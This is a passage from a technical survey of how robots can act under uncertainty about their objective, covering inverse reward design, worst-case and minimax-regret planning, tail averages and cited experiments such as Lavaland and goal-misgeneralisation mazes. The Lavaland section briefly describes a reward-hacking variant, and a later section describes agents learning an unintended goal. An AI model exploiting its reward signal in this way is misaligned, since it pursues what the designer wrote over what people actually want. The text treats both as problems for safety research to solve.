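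One policy beats another if its return is higher under every hypothesis. Cutting the corner beats tossing a coin between crossing and staying put, which gives (5, 2, −20). Randomising matters because it can beat a route that none of the four actions beats alone. For example, tossing a coin between the corner and the detour gives (6.5, 5.5, −5.5), which beats a fifth route with returns (6, 4.5, −8).

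Any policy that no other policy beats maximises some weighted average of the returns, with weights that are never negative. The proof is geometric:

1. Take the vector of the unbeaten policy, and consider all the points that are higher in every coordinate. None of them is achievable, or the policy would be beaten.
2. Both this region and the set of achievable vectors are convex, and they do not overlap, so a flat surface can separate them. (With two hypotheses it is a line, and with three it is a plane.)
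3. The direction at right angles to the surface gives one weight for each hypothesis. A negative weight would be impossible, because the region extends upwards without limit in every coordinate, and going far enough in that one would cross the surface.
4. The unbeaten policy lies on the surface, and every other achievable vector lies on it or below it. The policy therefore has the highest weighted average.

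Dividing the weights by their sum makes them look like probabilities. For example, the detour maximises the weighted average with weights of 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25, though it is not the best action under any single hypothesis. The argument also covers plans in which a robot learns as it goes, because the robot can choose at random between such plans before it starts.

The result does not show that the weights must be the robot's own probabilities. Staying put is also unbeaten, since nothing else does as well under H3. If H1 and H2 keep their relative odds, staying put maximises the average only when H3 has a weight of at least 5/6. A robot that gives H3 a probability of 0.10 can therefore choose an unbeaten policy by staying put, even though doing so does not maximise expected value under its own beliefs. The result rules out only policies that are beaten, and a cautious rule need not choose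 one of those.

The weights can't be read as the robot's probabilities without something like the independence argument, together with returns that mean the same thing under every hypothesis. A weight of 0.10 on a return of −40 contributes as much to the weighted sum as a weight of 0.01 on a return of −400, so the same choice fits both a more likely, smaller harm and a less likely, larger one.

### Combining reward functions from several environments

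Engineers often tune one reward function until it works in all their test environments, but a change that fixes one environment tends to break another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the engineer write a separate reward function for each environment. The method treats each function as evidence about the true reward, using the noisily rational model from the first section. The engineer's options are the functions they could have written, each judged by the robot behaviour it produces. Combining the evidence gives one posterior over the true reward, and the robot plans with its mean. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the uncertainty, and mention risk-averse planning as an alternative.

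They tested the method with people recruited online, who adjusted the weights with sliders. Thirty people worked on five grid worlds, and sixty worked on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each person wrote both separate reward functions and a joint one. Across the two studies, writing separate functions took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret in new environments. People also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Part of this advantage might have come from the Bayesian inference, so Ratner and colleagues also applied inference to the joint reward functions. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, but the separate functions still did better.

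The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types, and it largely disappeared with two or all five. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants also saw the trajectory they were supposed to produce, which a real engineer would have to work out. The studies compared ways for people to write rewards and did not test a different decision rule on the same posterior, so they show that planning with the mean can work well, but not that it works better than a cautious rule.

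### Helping with a goal that is still unclear

"Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous when there are three red keys, but the speaker's movements may show which door they are heading for. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that uses both kinds of evidence. It assumes that the human has a joint plan for the two of them, follows the human's half of it, and sometimes describes part of it aloud. A language model estimates how probable the actual words are, given each planned command that might lie behind them. Bayes' rule then gives a probability wᵢ for each combination of a goal and a plan. The assistant chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost:

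a* = argminₐ Σᵢ wᵢ·Qᵢ(s, a)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the estimated cost of reaching goal i from state s if the assistant does a now and both of them then follow the plan for goal i. All the costs come from actions, such as extra steps, so they are easier to compare across goals than the columns of the parcel table.

Each Qᵢ is calculated as if the assistant will act correctly for goal i from the next step on, which it could do only if it knew the goal by then. Researchers call this the QMDP approximation. It reduces a POMDP to one ordinary planning problem per goal, but it adds no value to an action for revealing the goal, because it assumes that the goal will be revealed anyway. In the example with two parcels, a QMDP robot adds 7.6 for the second trip to every first action. It therefore values cutting the corner at 13.1 and the detour at 12.0, so it cuts the corner, learns nothing and ends up with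 11.0. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that an assistant that gathers information would have to plan over its own future beliefs.

CLIPS was tested on 30 puzzles in which a simulated human needs keys and doors to reach one of four gems, and on 25 household tasks. In the puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a version that used only the instruction and 0.31 for one that used only the actions. A hundred people who judged the same puzzles averaged 0.67. Across both domains, the weaker assistants' plans were between 1.26 and 1.68 times as long as those of CLIPS. Two of these assistants were versions of CLIPS that also minimised expected cost but had less evidence, so the gap between them and CLIPS measures the value of the extra evidence, not of minimising expected cost.

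One puzzle does illustrate the rule. The human asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two, and only one leads to both the blue and the green gem. CLIPS opens that door, which serves both goals. Like the parcel detour, this is a compromise, and a robot that planned only for the most likely goal might miss it.

To match the information that the human judges had, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues froze the posterior before CLIPS began to help. CLIPS therefore planned as if the goal would become clear after one step, even though the set-up ensured that it never did. The full method can update its beliefs as it acts, but these experiments did not test that.

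CLIPS lists every possible goal, which is feasible with four gems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many to list. A neural network predicts the human's next actions and the rewards, and a tree search uses these predictions to plan several moves ahead under uncertainty. A simulated human working alone took 200 building actions and completed 70.8% of the house. With the assistant, on houses that were not in its training set, the human took 158 actions and the two together completed 79.8%. In a study with real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions players needed.

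The reward in this game suits the expected-value rule. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so placing a block raises the expected score whenever the block is more likely right than wrong. Removing a wrong block earns the point back. None of the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses is like H3, where a single mistake outweighs several good deliveries.

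## Inverse reward design and planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed inverse reward design to prevent mistakes such as driving into lava. Their robot infers a posterior over objectives from the reward function its designer wrote, then plans for the worst objective that still seems possible.

The inference is based on how engineers like Alice work: she tests her reward function in the environments she has in mind and adjusts it until the robot behaves well there. The finished function is therefore evidence about what she wants in those environments.

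### From a written reward to a posterior

Let w* be the weights Alice would choose if she had thought of everything, and let w̃ be the weights she writes down, called the proxy. The model assumes she expects a robot that mostly does what the proxy rewards, so that in the training environment it follows a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)). Averaging the features over those trajectories gives a vector φ̃, and w*·φ̃ is the true return that the proxy produces in training. Alice's choice of proxy then follows

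P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β·w*·φ̃)

This is the noisily rational choice from the first section, except that her options are now the reward functions she could have written. A higher β means she is better at writing them.

Suppose the training map has a four-step shortcut, with three of the steps on grass, and a six-step dirt path. Each step loses 1 point. Alice can write a function that penalises grass or one that doesn't, and for simplicity the robot takes the best route under whichever she writes. If grass doesn't matter to her, the dirt path scores −6 and the shortcut −4, so with β = 1 she penalises grass with probability 0.12. If each grass square loses a further 2 points, the shortcut scores −10, and she penalises grass with probability 0.98. Seeing a grass penalty therefore multiplies the odds that she cares about grass by about eight.

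She also left out a penalty for lava, but that is not evidence of anything, because the map has no lava and a penalty would not have changed the robot's route.

Bayes' rule turns the designer model into a posterior over the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·φ̃) / Z̃(w), where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β·w·φ(w′)) dw′

Here φ(w′) stands for the average features the robot would have collected if Alice had written w′ instead. Z̃(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies she could have written add up to 1, and it can't be dropped because it depends on w. Without it, the posterior would favour any w that assigns high reward to every trajectory, such as one that adds 100 points to each. Dividing by Z̃(w) removes this advantage, because the 100 points would be added whichever proxy she wrote.

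Z̃(w) depends on w, so it can't be ignored when sampling from the posterior, unlike the usual constant in Bayes' rule, which sums over the candidates for w and is the same for all of them. The two are easy to confuse, and one of the referees did so in the reports that NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, put online. Computing Z̃(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward function Alice might have written, to find out what the robot would have done. That is impossible when there are infinitely many.

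Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. In one, they draw a finite number of weight vectors, plan for each of them in the training environment, and replace the integral with a sum. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself among the vectors. In the other, they integrate over the trajectories the robot could follow instead of the functions Alice could write:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

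With this constant, the posterior is the one that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would produce from demonstrations. The robot works out what it would do in the training environment if it optimized the proxy, then infers the weights as if it had seen an expert do this β times. It uses a larger β if it thinks Alice is good at writing reward functions.

Neither approximation helps with lava, whose weight still depends entirely on the prior P(w). The robot therefore has to be told how bad lava might be. A referee also commented that the draft did not discuss the prior at all.

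### Planning for the lowest return

The planner draws a set of weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ from the posterior and looks for the trajectory whose lowest return is highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. For the whole path at once, the robot chooses

ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

and step by step it chooses

ξ* = argmax_ξ Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at step t. In the stepwise form, a different weight vector can be the worst one at each step.

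Suppose there are two unfamiliar kinds of tile, red and blue, and two weight vectors. Under w₁ a red tile gives −10 and a blue tile gives 0, and under w₂ these values are swapped. A path that crosses one tile of each colour returns −10 under either vector, so the whole-path planner scores it −10. The stepwise planner picks the worse vector separately for each tile and scores the path −20. If a detour around both tiles returns −15, the whole-path planner crosses them and the stepwise planner takes the detour. The stepwise score can never be higher than the whole-path score, because the whole-path planner must use the same weight vector for the entire path. In this example, the stepwise planner guards against a person who hates both colours, although neither vector describes such a person.

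The stepwise form is still an ordinary Markov decision process in which each state has the reward minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s), so any standard planner can solve it. The whole-path form is not, because a step's effect on the lowest return depends on the route that led to it, which violates the Markov property. If the robot has already crossed a red tile, its returns so far are −10 under w₁ and 0 under w₂. Crossing a blue tile would make both returns −10, leaving the lowest return unchanged. For a robot that has crossed no red tile, the same blue tile reduces the lowest return by 10. The planner therefore has to compare totals for complete paths, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a linear-programming method for doing so.

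In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the stepwise form substantially more reliable, and this choice affected the results more than anything else they varied in the planner. They suspect the reason is sampling. The stepwise form works if each kind of terrain has a bad weight in at least one sampled vector, whereas the whole-path form needs a single vector with bad weights for all of them. If three unfamiliar terrains each have an independent 10% chance of being terrible and the robot draws 20 vectors, the chance that some vector has all three terrible is about 2%, while the chance that each terrain is terrible in at least one vector is about 68%. If this explanation is right, the extra pessimism of the stepwise form makes up for a small sample and might hurt a robot that could draw a very large one. They did not test the explanation.

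In the parcel example, the lowest return is −40 for crossing the patch, −10 for cutting the corner, −1 for the detour and 0 for staying put, so the robot stays put (D). The stepwise form gives the same result, since H3 has the lowest weight for squares both inside the patch and along its edge. The result depends on where the zero is, because staying put beats the detour by only one point.

This calculation does not use the probabilities 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, which is an advantage when nobody can defend them. The prior for lava is usually a guess, and the worst-case rule requires only a list of possible weights. Splitting H1 into variants makes no difference either. But the choice of plan depends on which hypotheses are included. Without H3, the lowest returns are 4, 6, 5 and 0, and the robot cuts the corner (B). Someone has to decide whether a probability of 0.10, or 0.001, is high enough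 to include a hypothesis.

When the robot samples its hypotheses, the sample size determines how likely it is to consider H3. Ten draws from the parcel posterior miss H3 with probability 0.35, and when they do, the robot almost always cuts the corner. Fifty draws miss it with probability 0.005. An engineer who increases the sample to make the calculation more accurate also makes the robot more cautious, perhaps without intending to.

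### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The true objective is to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared how often the robot went onto lava in test runs when it used inverse reward design, under each of the two approximations, and when it treated the proxy as the true objective.

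The problem has four versions. In the version for side effects, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but the proxy's weight for lava is meaningless because training included no lava. The version for reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer did not intend, has two sensors with three features each. Both identify the terrain correctly during training. In the test, lava produces the same readings as the target on one sensor and the same readings as grass on the other, so a robot that relies on the first sensor heads for the lava.

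The two harder versions remove the convenient features. For each square, the robot receives a list of 50 numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain. The designer wants to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has forgotten that lava might exist. In the "raw observations" version, the designer uses 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains to fit a linear function from the 50 numbers to the points. In the "classifier features" version, the designer first trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, then assigns points to the labels. Neither version has a label for lava, so the score lava gets is arbitrary.

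The robot with inverse reward design went onto lava less often than the literal robot in the versions for side effects and reward hacking, and the results for raw observations were similar. The last result is the most interesting because the robot avoided a terrain that neither it nor the designer had a name for. Many weightings of the 50 numbers fit the familiar terrain equally well, but some of them score lava very badly, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids it.

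Classifier features were much harder for all the methods. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. Inverse reward design also did worse because its inference relies on the classifier's terrain labels, which are not a linear function of the observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the results as bar charts and give no percentages in the text.

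The results are a proof of concept, as one of the NIPS referees said when asking for a realistic problem with a reward function from a real person. Nobody wrote the proxies in Lavaland. The first two versions used random weights, and the other two used the fixed points above. Ratner and colleagues later had people write the functions, but their robot planned with the mean. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the posterior from that of the planner, because the only baseline uses neither. The planner also had an advantage, because it had won the preliminary comparison, which used the same features as the side-effect and reward-hacking versions.

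The main outcome measure is a bigger problem, because the share of runs that touch lava is lowest for a robot that never moves. The example maps in the paper show the robot going round the lava and reaching the target, so it clearly moves at least some of the time.

### Worst-case rules without a posterior

The worst-case rule doesn't need probabilities, and researchers had already used it without Bayes' rule. In 2007, Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* treated learning from an expert as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the reward weights under which that policy does worst compared with the expert's. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the engineer has to define each feature so that more of it is better. In each round, the algorithm solves an ordinary planning problem to find the best policy for the current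 weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did badly. At the end, the learner picks one of these policies at random.

The learned policy is never worse than the expert's, apart from estimation errors, and it can be better. In a driving simulator, one expert drove fast without caring about hitting other cars and had 1.1 collisions per second. The learner drove equally fast and had 0.5 collisions per second. When another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, the learner drove at medium speed and did neither.

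Without an expert, the opponent picks the reward that gives the learner the lowest return, as in Lavaland. The learner again drove at medium speed without collisions, which Syed and Schapire call the best policy for the worst-case reward. But their scoring gives a collision-free car the same lowest return at any speed, because in the worst case the person cares only about collisions or only about staying on the road. The rule therefore gives the learner no reason to drive fast.

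In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) use the expert only to narrow down the possible reward weight vectors. They keep a vector if the expert's return under it is within ε of the best possible, and the agent then maximises its lowest return over the remaining vectors. They illustrate the difference from Syed and Schapire's method with two routes. The expert's route is worth 100 under one vector and 70 under another, and the other route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both vectors remain. Syed and Schapire's learner keeps to the expert's route, because the alternative could be 10 points worse. Huang and colleagues' agent chooses the alternative, because its lowest return is 90, compared with 70 for the expert's route.

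They proved that this problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time if ordinary planning problems can, although the exact algorithm is slow in practice. Their faster algorithm is approximate, with an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. They also suggest that the planner in inverse reward design may be too pessimistic, since it looks for the worst case at each step or on each path. Their own agent looks for the worst case of a policy's average return, so it can gain by randomising. Suppose one path crosses a red tile and another a blue one, with the rewards from the earlier example. Either path has a lowest return of −10, while tossing a coin between them averages −5 under both vectors. It is debatable whether the coin toss is safer, because the person hates one particular tile and the robot still has an even chance of driving over it.

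In their grid world, the expert's map was 10 by 10 with four kinds of terrain, and the agent's was 50 by 50 with a fifth. The agent avoided the fifth terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert, while an agent with a random weight for the new terrain crossed it. As with lava, the demonstrations did not determine the new terrain's weight. The worst value on the list is −1, the lowest that Huang and colleagues allow, so the agent's caution came from the choice of range.

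Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the idea to reward functions that need not be linear. They start from a proxy and a reference policy, and assume that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The agent maximises its return under the worst reward function that fits this description. After rescaling the proxy so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the problem reduces to maximising

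r·E[R] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E[R]²)

E[R] is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far the states and actions it visits depart from those of the reference policy. If r is 1, only the proxy counts. As r falls, the agent has to stay closer to the reference policy. The assumption doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be where the reference policy never goes, so the agent has strong reason to avoid those places, as with lava. Here, though, the avoidance follows from the definition of the problem and not from a prior.

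Liu and colleagues tested the method on five problems, including traffic control, pandemic policy and the training of a language model. It had a better worst-case return than an earlier method that also keeps the agent near a reference policy. This is expected, since their agent was trained to maximise worst-case return. On the true reward it was only competitive. In the language-model problem it also had a better worst-case return than an ensemble, which combines several learned reward models. The ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

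### Good things the robot has not seen

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the main objection to their own planner. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but also a giant pot of gold. The worst-case rule causes this however good the inference is, because adding a hypothesis can never raise an action's lowest return. Suppose the parcel robot considers a fourth hypothesis, H4, under which crossing the patch would delight the person and return 1,000. Even if H4 has a probability of 0.3, the lowest return for crossing is still −40.

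Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, saw this behaviour in a 12-by-12 grid world. He combined the stepwise worst-case planner with questions to a simulated person, and compared it with a planner that subtracts the variance of the reward from its average. With 100 sampled vectors, the worst-case planner tended to stay near its starting point, as did the other planner with a heavy variance penalty, which he calls "blindness to success". A light variance penalty did best overall. With a heavy one, unlike with the worst-case rule, the robot may prefer an action that is certainly harmful to one that is good under every hypothesis but by an uncertain amount.

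In Liampas's comparison of a planner with the light penalty and one that maximised expected reward, the cautious robot gave up a lot of reward while it was unsure, but this loss disappeared at about the time the answers had settled the objective. Demonstrations can also settle the objective. Huang and colleagues modified a task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart by placing two unexplained blocks, one blue and one yellow, on either side of the centre. An expert who had seen only the blue block avoided it, and an agent that learned from this expert avoided both blocks. After the agent had also learned from an expert who moved freely past the yellow block, it did so too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to settling the objective.

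Another remedy is to consider fewer hypotheses. Liu and colleagues were concerned that a large set of possible rewards would make the agent too cautious, so they also tried a version that rules out the most far-fetched rewards by allowing only weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. This version did best when the worst case came from the same family of rewards. Its advantage shrank when the reward depended on features it had not seen in training, while the general version lost very little performance. Removing hypotheses can make a robot less cautious, but it leaves the robot unprotected if one of the removed hypotheses is true.

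How much reward a robot gives up by being cautious depends on what else it can do. In Lavaland only 5% of the test map is lava, so the robot can usually reach the target over dirt and grass with a few extra steps. The parcel robot has no such route, because even the detour touches the edge of the patch. It stays put, so the person gets no parcel. This saves 1 point under H3 but loses the 5 points that the detour would have earned under H1 and H2, which together have a probability of 0.90.

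## Minimising the largest regret

The worst-case rule keeps the parcel robot at home because it takes no account of what the robot gives up by staying there. The regret rule, also called minimax regret, does so by minimising the largest shortfall from the best policy for each hypothesis:

π* = argmin_π max_r [max_π′ v(π′, r) − v(π, r)]

Here r runs over the possible reward functions and π′ over the policies the robot could have followed instead. The best returns in the parcel table are 10 under H1, 6 under H2 and 0 under H3, which gives these regrets:

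| Action | H1 | H2 | H3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cross the patch | 0 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| B: cut its corner | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C: detour that brushes the edge | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| D: stay put | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The robot takes the detour (C). Whatever the person wants, no other action would have been more than 5 points better. (Brown and colleagues measure regret against a demonstrator instead, and the criterion that Shah and colleagues call "minimum regret" takes an average.)

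Regan and Boutilier applied the rule to planning with uncertain rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, though the paper dates from 2009). They trace it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They argue for it on the grounds that it penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that function.

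Suppose the parcel robot adds a hypothesis H5, under which the person is already so late that the parcel hardly helps. Crossing then returns −49 and every other action returns −50. The worst-case robot now crosses the patch, because the lowest return from crossing, −49, is higher than the lowest return from any other action. It chooses crossing for a one-point advantage under H5, despite the −40 under H3. The regrets under H5 are 0 or 1, so the largest regrets in the table don't change and the regret robot still takes the detour.

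### Choosing at random

The robot can lower its maximum regret from 5 to 4 by cutting the corner one time in three and taking the detour otherwise. Its average regret is then (2 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4 under H1, 0.67 under H2 and (10 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4 under H3. No mixture of the four actions has a lower maximum. If H1 has a weight of 3/4 and H3 a weight of 1/4, the weighted regret is 4 for the corner and the detour, 7.5 for staying put and 10 for crossing. Every mixture therefore has a weighted regret of at least 4, so its regret under H1 or H3 is at least 4.

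The figure of 4 is only an average, as with the coin toss between the red and blue tiles, so the robot still loses 10 if H3 is true and it happens to cut the corner.

### Objections to the rule

Like the worst-case rule, the regret rule uses no probabilities, so its choice depends heavily on which hypotheses are listed. Without H3, crossing and cutting the corner would tie, each with a largest regret of 2.

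The rule also gives too much weight to possible high returns, which the worst-case rule ignores. Under hypothesis H4 from the previous section, crossing the patch returns 1,000. If the other actions return what they do under H1, their regrets under H4 are between 992 and 1,000, while the largest regret for crossing is still 40. The robot would therefore cross even if H4 had a probability of one in a million.

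An action the robot never takes can also change its choice. Suppose there is a fifth option, driving through the patch at full speed, with returns of 20, 4 and −100. Its largest regret is 100, so the robot rejects it. But it raises the best return under H1 from 10 to 20, so the detour's largest regret becomes 15 and the corner's becomes 12. The robot then switches from the detour to cutting the corner, although the returns of both are unchanged. Adding a rejected option would not make the expected-value rule or the worst-case rule switch between them. Anyone who uses the regret rule therefore has to decide which actions count as real alternatives.

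### Computing the policy

In a table with four actions the calculation is trivial, but a Markov decision process has a huge number of policies. Regan and Boutilier also start from a continuous range of rewards, such as a lower and an upper bound for each action in each state. They want the smallest δ for which some policy π satisfies

v(π′, r) − v(π, r) ≤ δ for every policy π′ and every possible reward r

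Only the corners of the range matter, because the regret of a fixed policy is always greatest at one of them. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 unknown rewards, though, and 2⁵⁰ corners, which is more than 10¹⁵. Regan and Boutilier treat the problem as a game against an opponent and add constraints only as they need them:

1. They find the best policy against a short list of opponents, each made up of a reward function and the best policy for it.
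2. They let the opponent choose freely, and look for the reward under which this policy has the largest regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the one from step 1, they stop. Otherwise they add the new opponent to the list and start again.

In the parcel example, the robot crosses when the list contains only H1. The opponent replies with H3, which gives a regret of 40. The robot's best reply to H1 and H3 together is the one-in-three mixture, with a regret of 4. The opponent can't raise the regret above 4, so the search ends without using H2.

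Step 1 is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle quickly. Step 2 is harder because the opponent chooses both a reward function and a rival policy, and the return depends on the product of the two. Regan and Boutilier solve it with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, which is feasible only for small problems. Under the worst-case rule, the opponent chooses only a reward function, so a pair of linear programs is enough. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast on every instance is unlikely to exist. Planning one step at a time doesn't help, because it would let the opponent change the reward at each step, as in the example with the red and blue tiles.

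The 2010 paper avoids step 2 by using the fact that the opponent only needs rival policies that are best for some possible reward. With the three parcel hypotheses, these are A, B and D, though the robot itself can still choose C. Given a list of such policies, the planner solves one small linear program for each, to find the reward under which that rival beats the robot's policy by the most. On tiny problems with 3 to 7 states, this took roughly a tenth of the time.

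The algorithm πWitness builds the list of policies. It starts with one policy, changes the action in a single state and checks whether the changed policy beats every listed policy under some possible reward. If it does, the algorithm adds the best policy for that reward to the list. It stops when no such change to any listed policy passes this check.

The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers describe the reward. With 64 states, the list averaged about 10 policies for four numbers, 760 for six and 6,100 for eight, and computing it for eight took more than 22 hours on average. A partial list is often enough. If some policy on it comes within ε of the best achievable return under each possible reward, the resulting policy's largest regret is within 2ε of the minimum. With 256 states and six numbers, 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding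 them took less than two hours, and each regret calculation afterwards took less than half a second.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found a faster way to list the policies that are best for some possible reward. Each policy is best throughout a flat-sided region of the space of rewards, and their algorithm crosses each side in turn to find the neighbouring policy. Unlike in πWitness, the work per policy doesn't grow with the number already found. On problems with 64 states and four reward parameters, an approximate version came within 5% of the minimax regret in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for πWitness. But the approximate version can't choose the most useful policies first, so it needed about 730 policies to get that close, while πWitness needed 72.

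### Asking questions that reduce regret

Regan and Boutilier wanted a fast calculation because they planned to repeat it while a person answered questions. In the parcel example, the detour's largest regret, 5, occurs under H1, so the robot could ask whether the ground matters at all. If the answer is no, it crosses and its regret is 0. If the answer is yes, H2 and H3 remain, and the detour's largest regret falls to 1.

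Their questions have the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current range, so each answer halves the range. They multiply the width of each range by how often the robot's policy, or the opponent's, takes that action in that state, and ask about the reward with the largest product. Learning more about a reward that affects neither policy can't reduce the regret, however uncertain that reward is.

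They tested this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The robot had a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. The ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width at the end. Always asking about the widest range reduced the total to 15.6%, but the regret fell more slowly. In a second test, on dividing computing resources between two servers, the regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. Using the worst-case rule both to plan and to choose questions covered 68% of the pairs and gave worse policies. In both tests, the regret method had a better worst-case return than the worst-case rule for most of the questioning, because its questions were more useful.

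A simulated person answered every question correctly. A real person's mistake could exclude the true reward, and the bound on the regret would no longer be valid. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. Their later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2011), improved the approximation during questioning by adding policies to the list and removing others.

### Training on the environments with the largest regret

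*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to a different kind of uncertainty. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that happened to match the intended one in training, and pursues it competently in places where the two differ. In the paper's example, a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze may learn to go to the top-left corner if the cheese is nearly always there during training.

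The uncertainty here is about which environments the agent will meet, with no posterior over objectives. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward for the true goal in every maze, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in rare cases. Their method would therefore not help when lava has an arbitrary score, because training on more mazes with lava would only teach the robot to act on that score.

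Their first theorem concerns an agent whose expected return in training is within ε of the highest possible, where returns lie between 0 and 1. If the mazes that distinguish the two goals make up at most a fraction ε of training, some policy meets this standard and still pursues the wrong goal everywhere. For example, if those mazes make up 1% of training, ignoring the cheese in them lowers the expected training return by at most 0.01. If the agent later meets only such mazes, and pursuing the wrong goal loses more than 0.5 in each, its average loss is also more than 0.5.

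The second theorem shows that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum, its return on any mixture of the same mazes is within ε of the best possible. This holds because the agent can see which maze it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them and the minimum is 0. The parcel robot can't see which hypothesis is true, and its minimum is 4. An appendix covers agents that can't observe the whole maze, for which the guarantee weakens by up to the regret that no policy can avoid.

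The theorems' results differ partly because both use the same ε. An agent within 0.01 of the minimum largest regret must be nearly optimal in every maze, which is much harder than being nearly optimal on average. The first theorem shows that a bad policy can meet the ε threshold, but not that training will find one, so much of the argument depends on the experiments.

The experiments used three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training mazes but plentiful in the test mazes, where a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting spare ones. The share of distinguishing mazes in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

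Ordinary training on a fixed mixture needed a share of about 10% in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The regret-based methods store the mazes with the highest estimated regret and train on those. In the corner task, all of them learned the right goal at 1%, and some learned it at lower shares. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the mazes in its store. When given the exact best return for each maze, it did well in all three tasks at every share above zero.

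The best possible return in a maze is rarely known exactly, so the practical version of ACCEL uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. This version did worse than ordinary training in the key task. When there are few chests, the agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so the estimate misses much of the regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that current methods do not always find the minimax-regret policy. With no distinguishing mazes in training, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them.

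They also trained agents by the worst-case rule, using the mazes with the lowest returns. For most training mixtures in the corner task, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the stored mazes, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The agents learned almost nothing and did badly even in mazes with the cheese in the corner. The regret-based methods soon dropped unsolvable mazes from their stores because those mazes have a regret of 0.

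## Balancing average return against the worst outcomes

The worst-case and regret rules ignore probabilities, so a single far-fetched hypothesis can decide what the robot does. The expected-value rule uses probabilities, but it treats two posteriors with the same mean the same way, even if the bad cases are much worse in one of them. The tail-average rule, also called CVaR, lies in between. It uses probabilities but averages a policy's return only over the part of the posterior where that policy does worst.

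How large that part is depends on α. If α is 0.8, it is the worst 20% of the probability, as in the example that broke the independence condition. The parcel table has these tail averages for that fraction and three others:

| Worst share of the probability | A: cross | B: cut corner | C: detour | D: stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (α = 0.9) | −40 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| 20% (α = 0.8) | −18 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
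| 70% (α = 0.3) | −0.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 100% (α = 0) | 2.9 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 0 |

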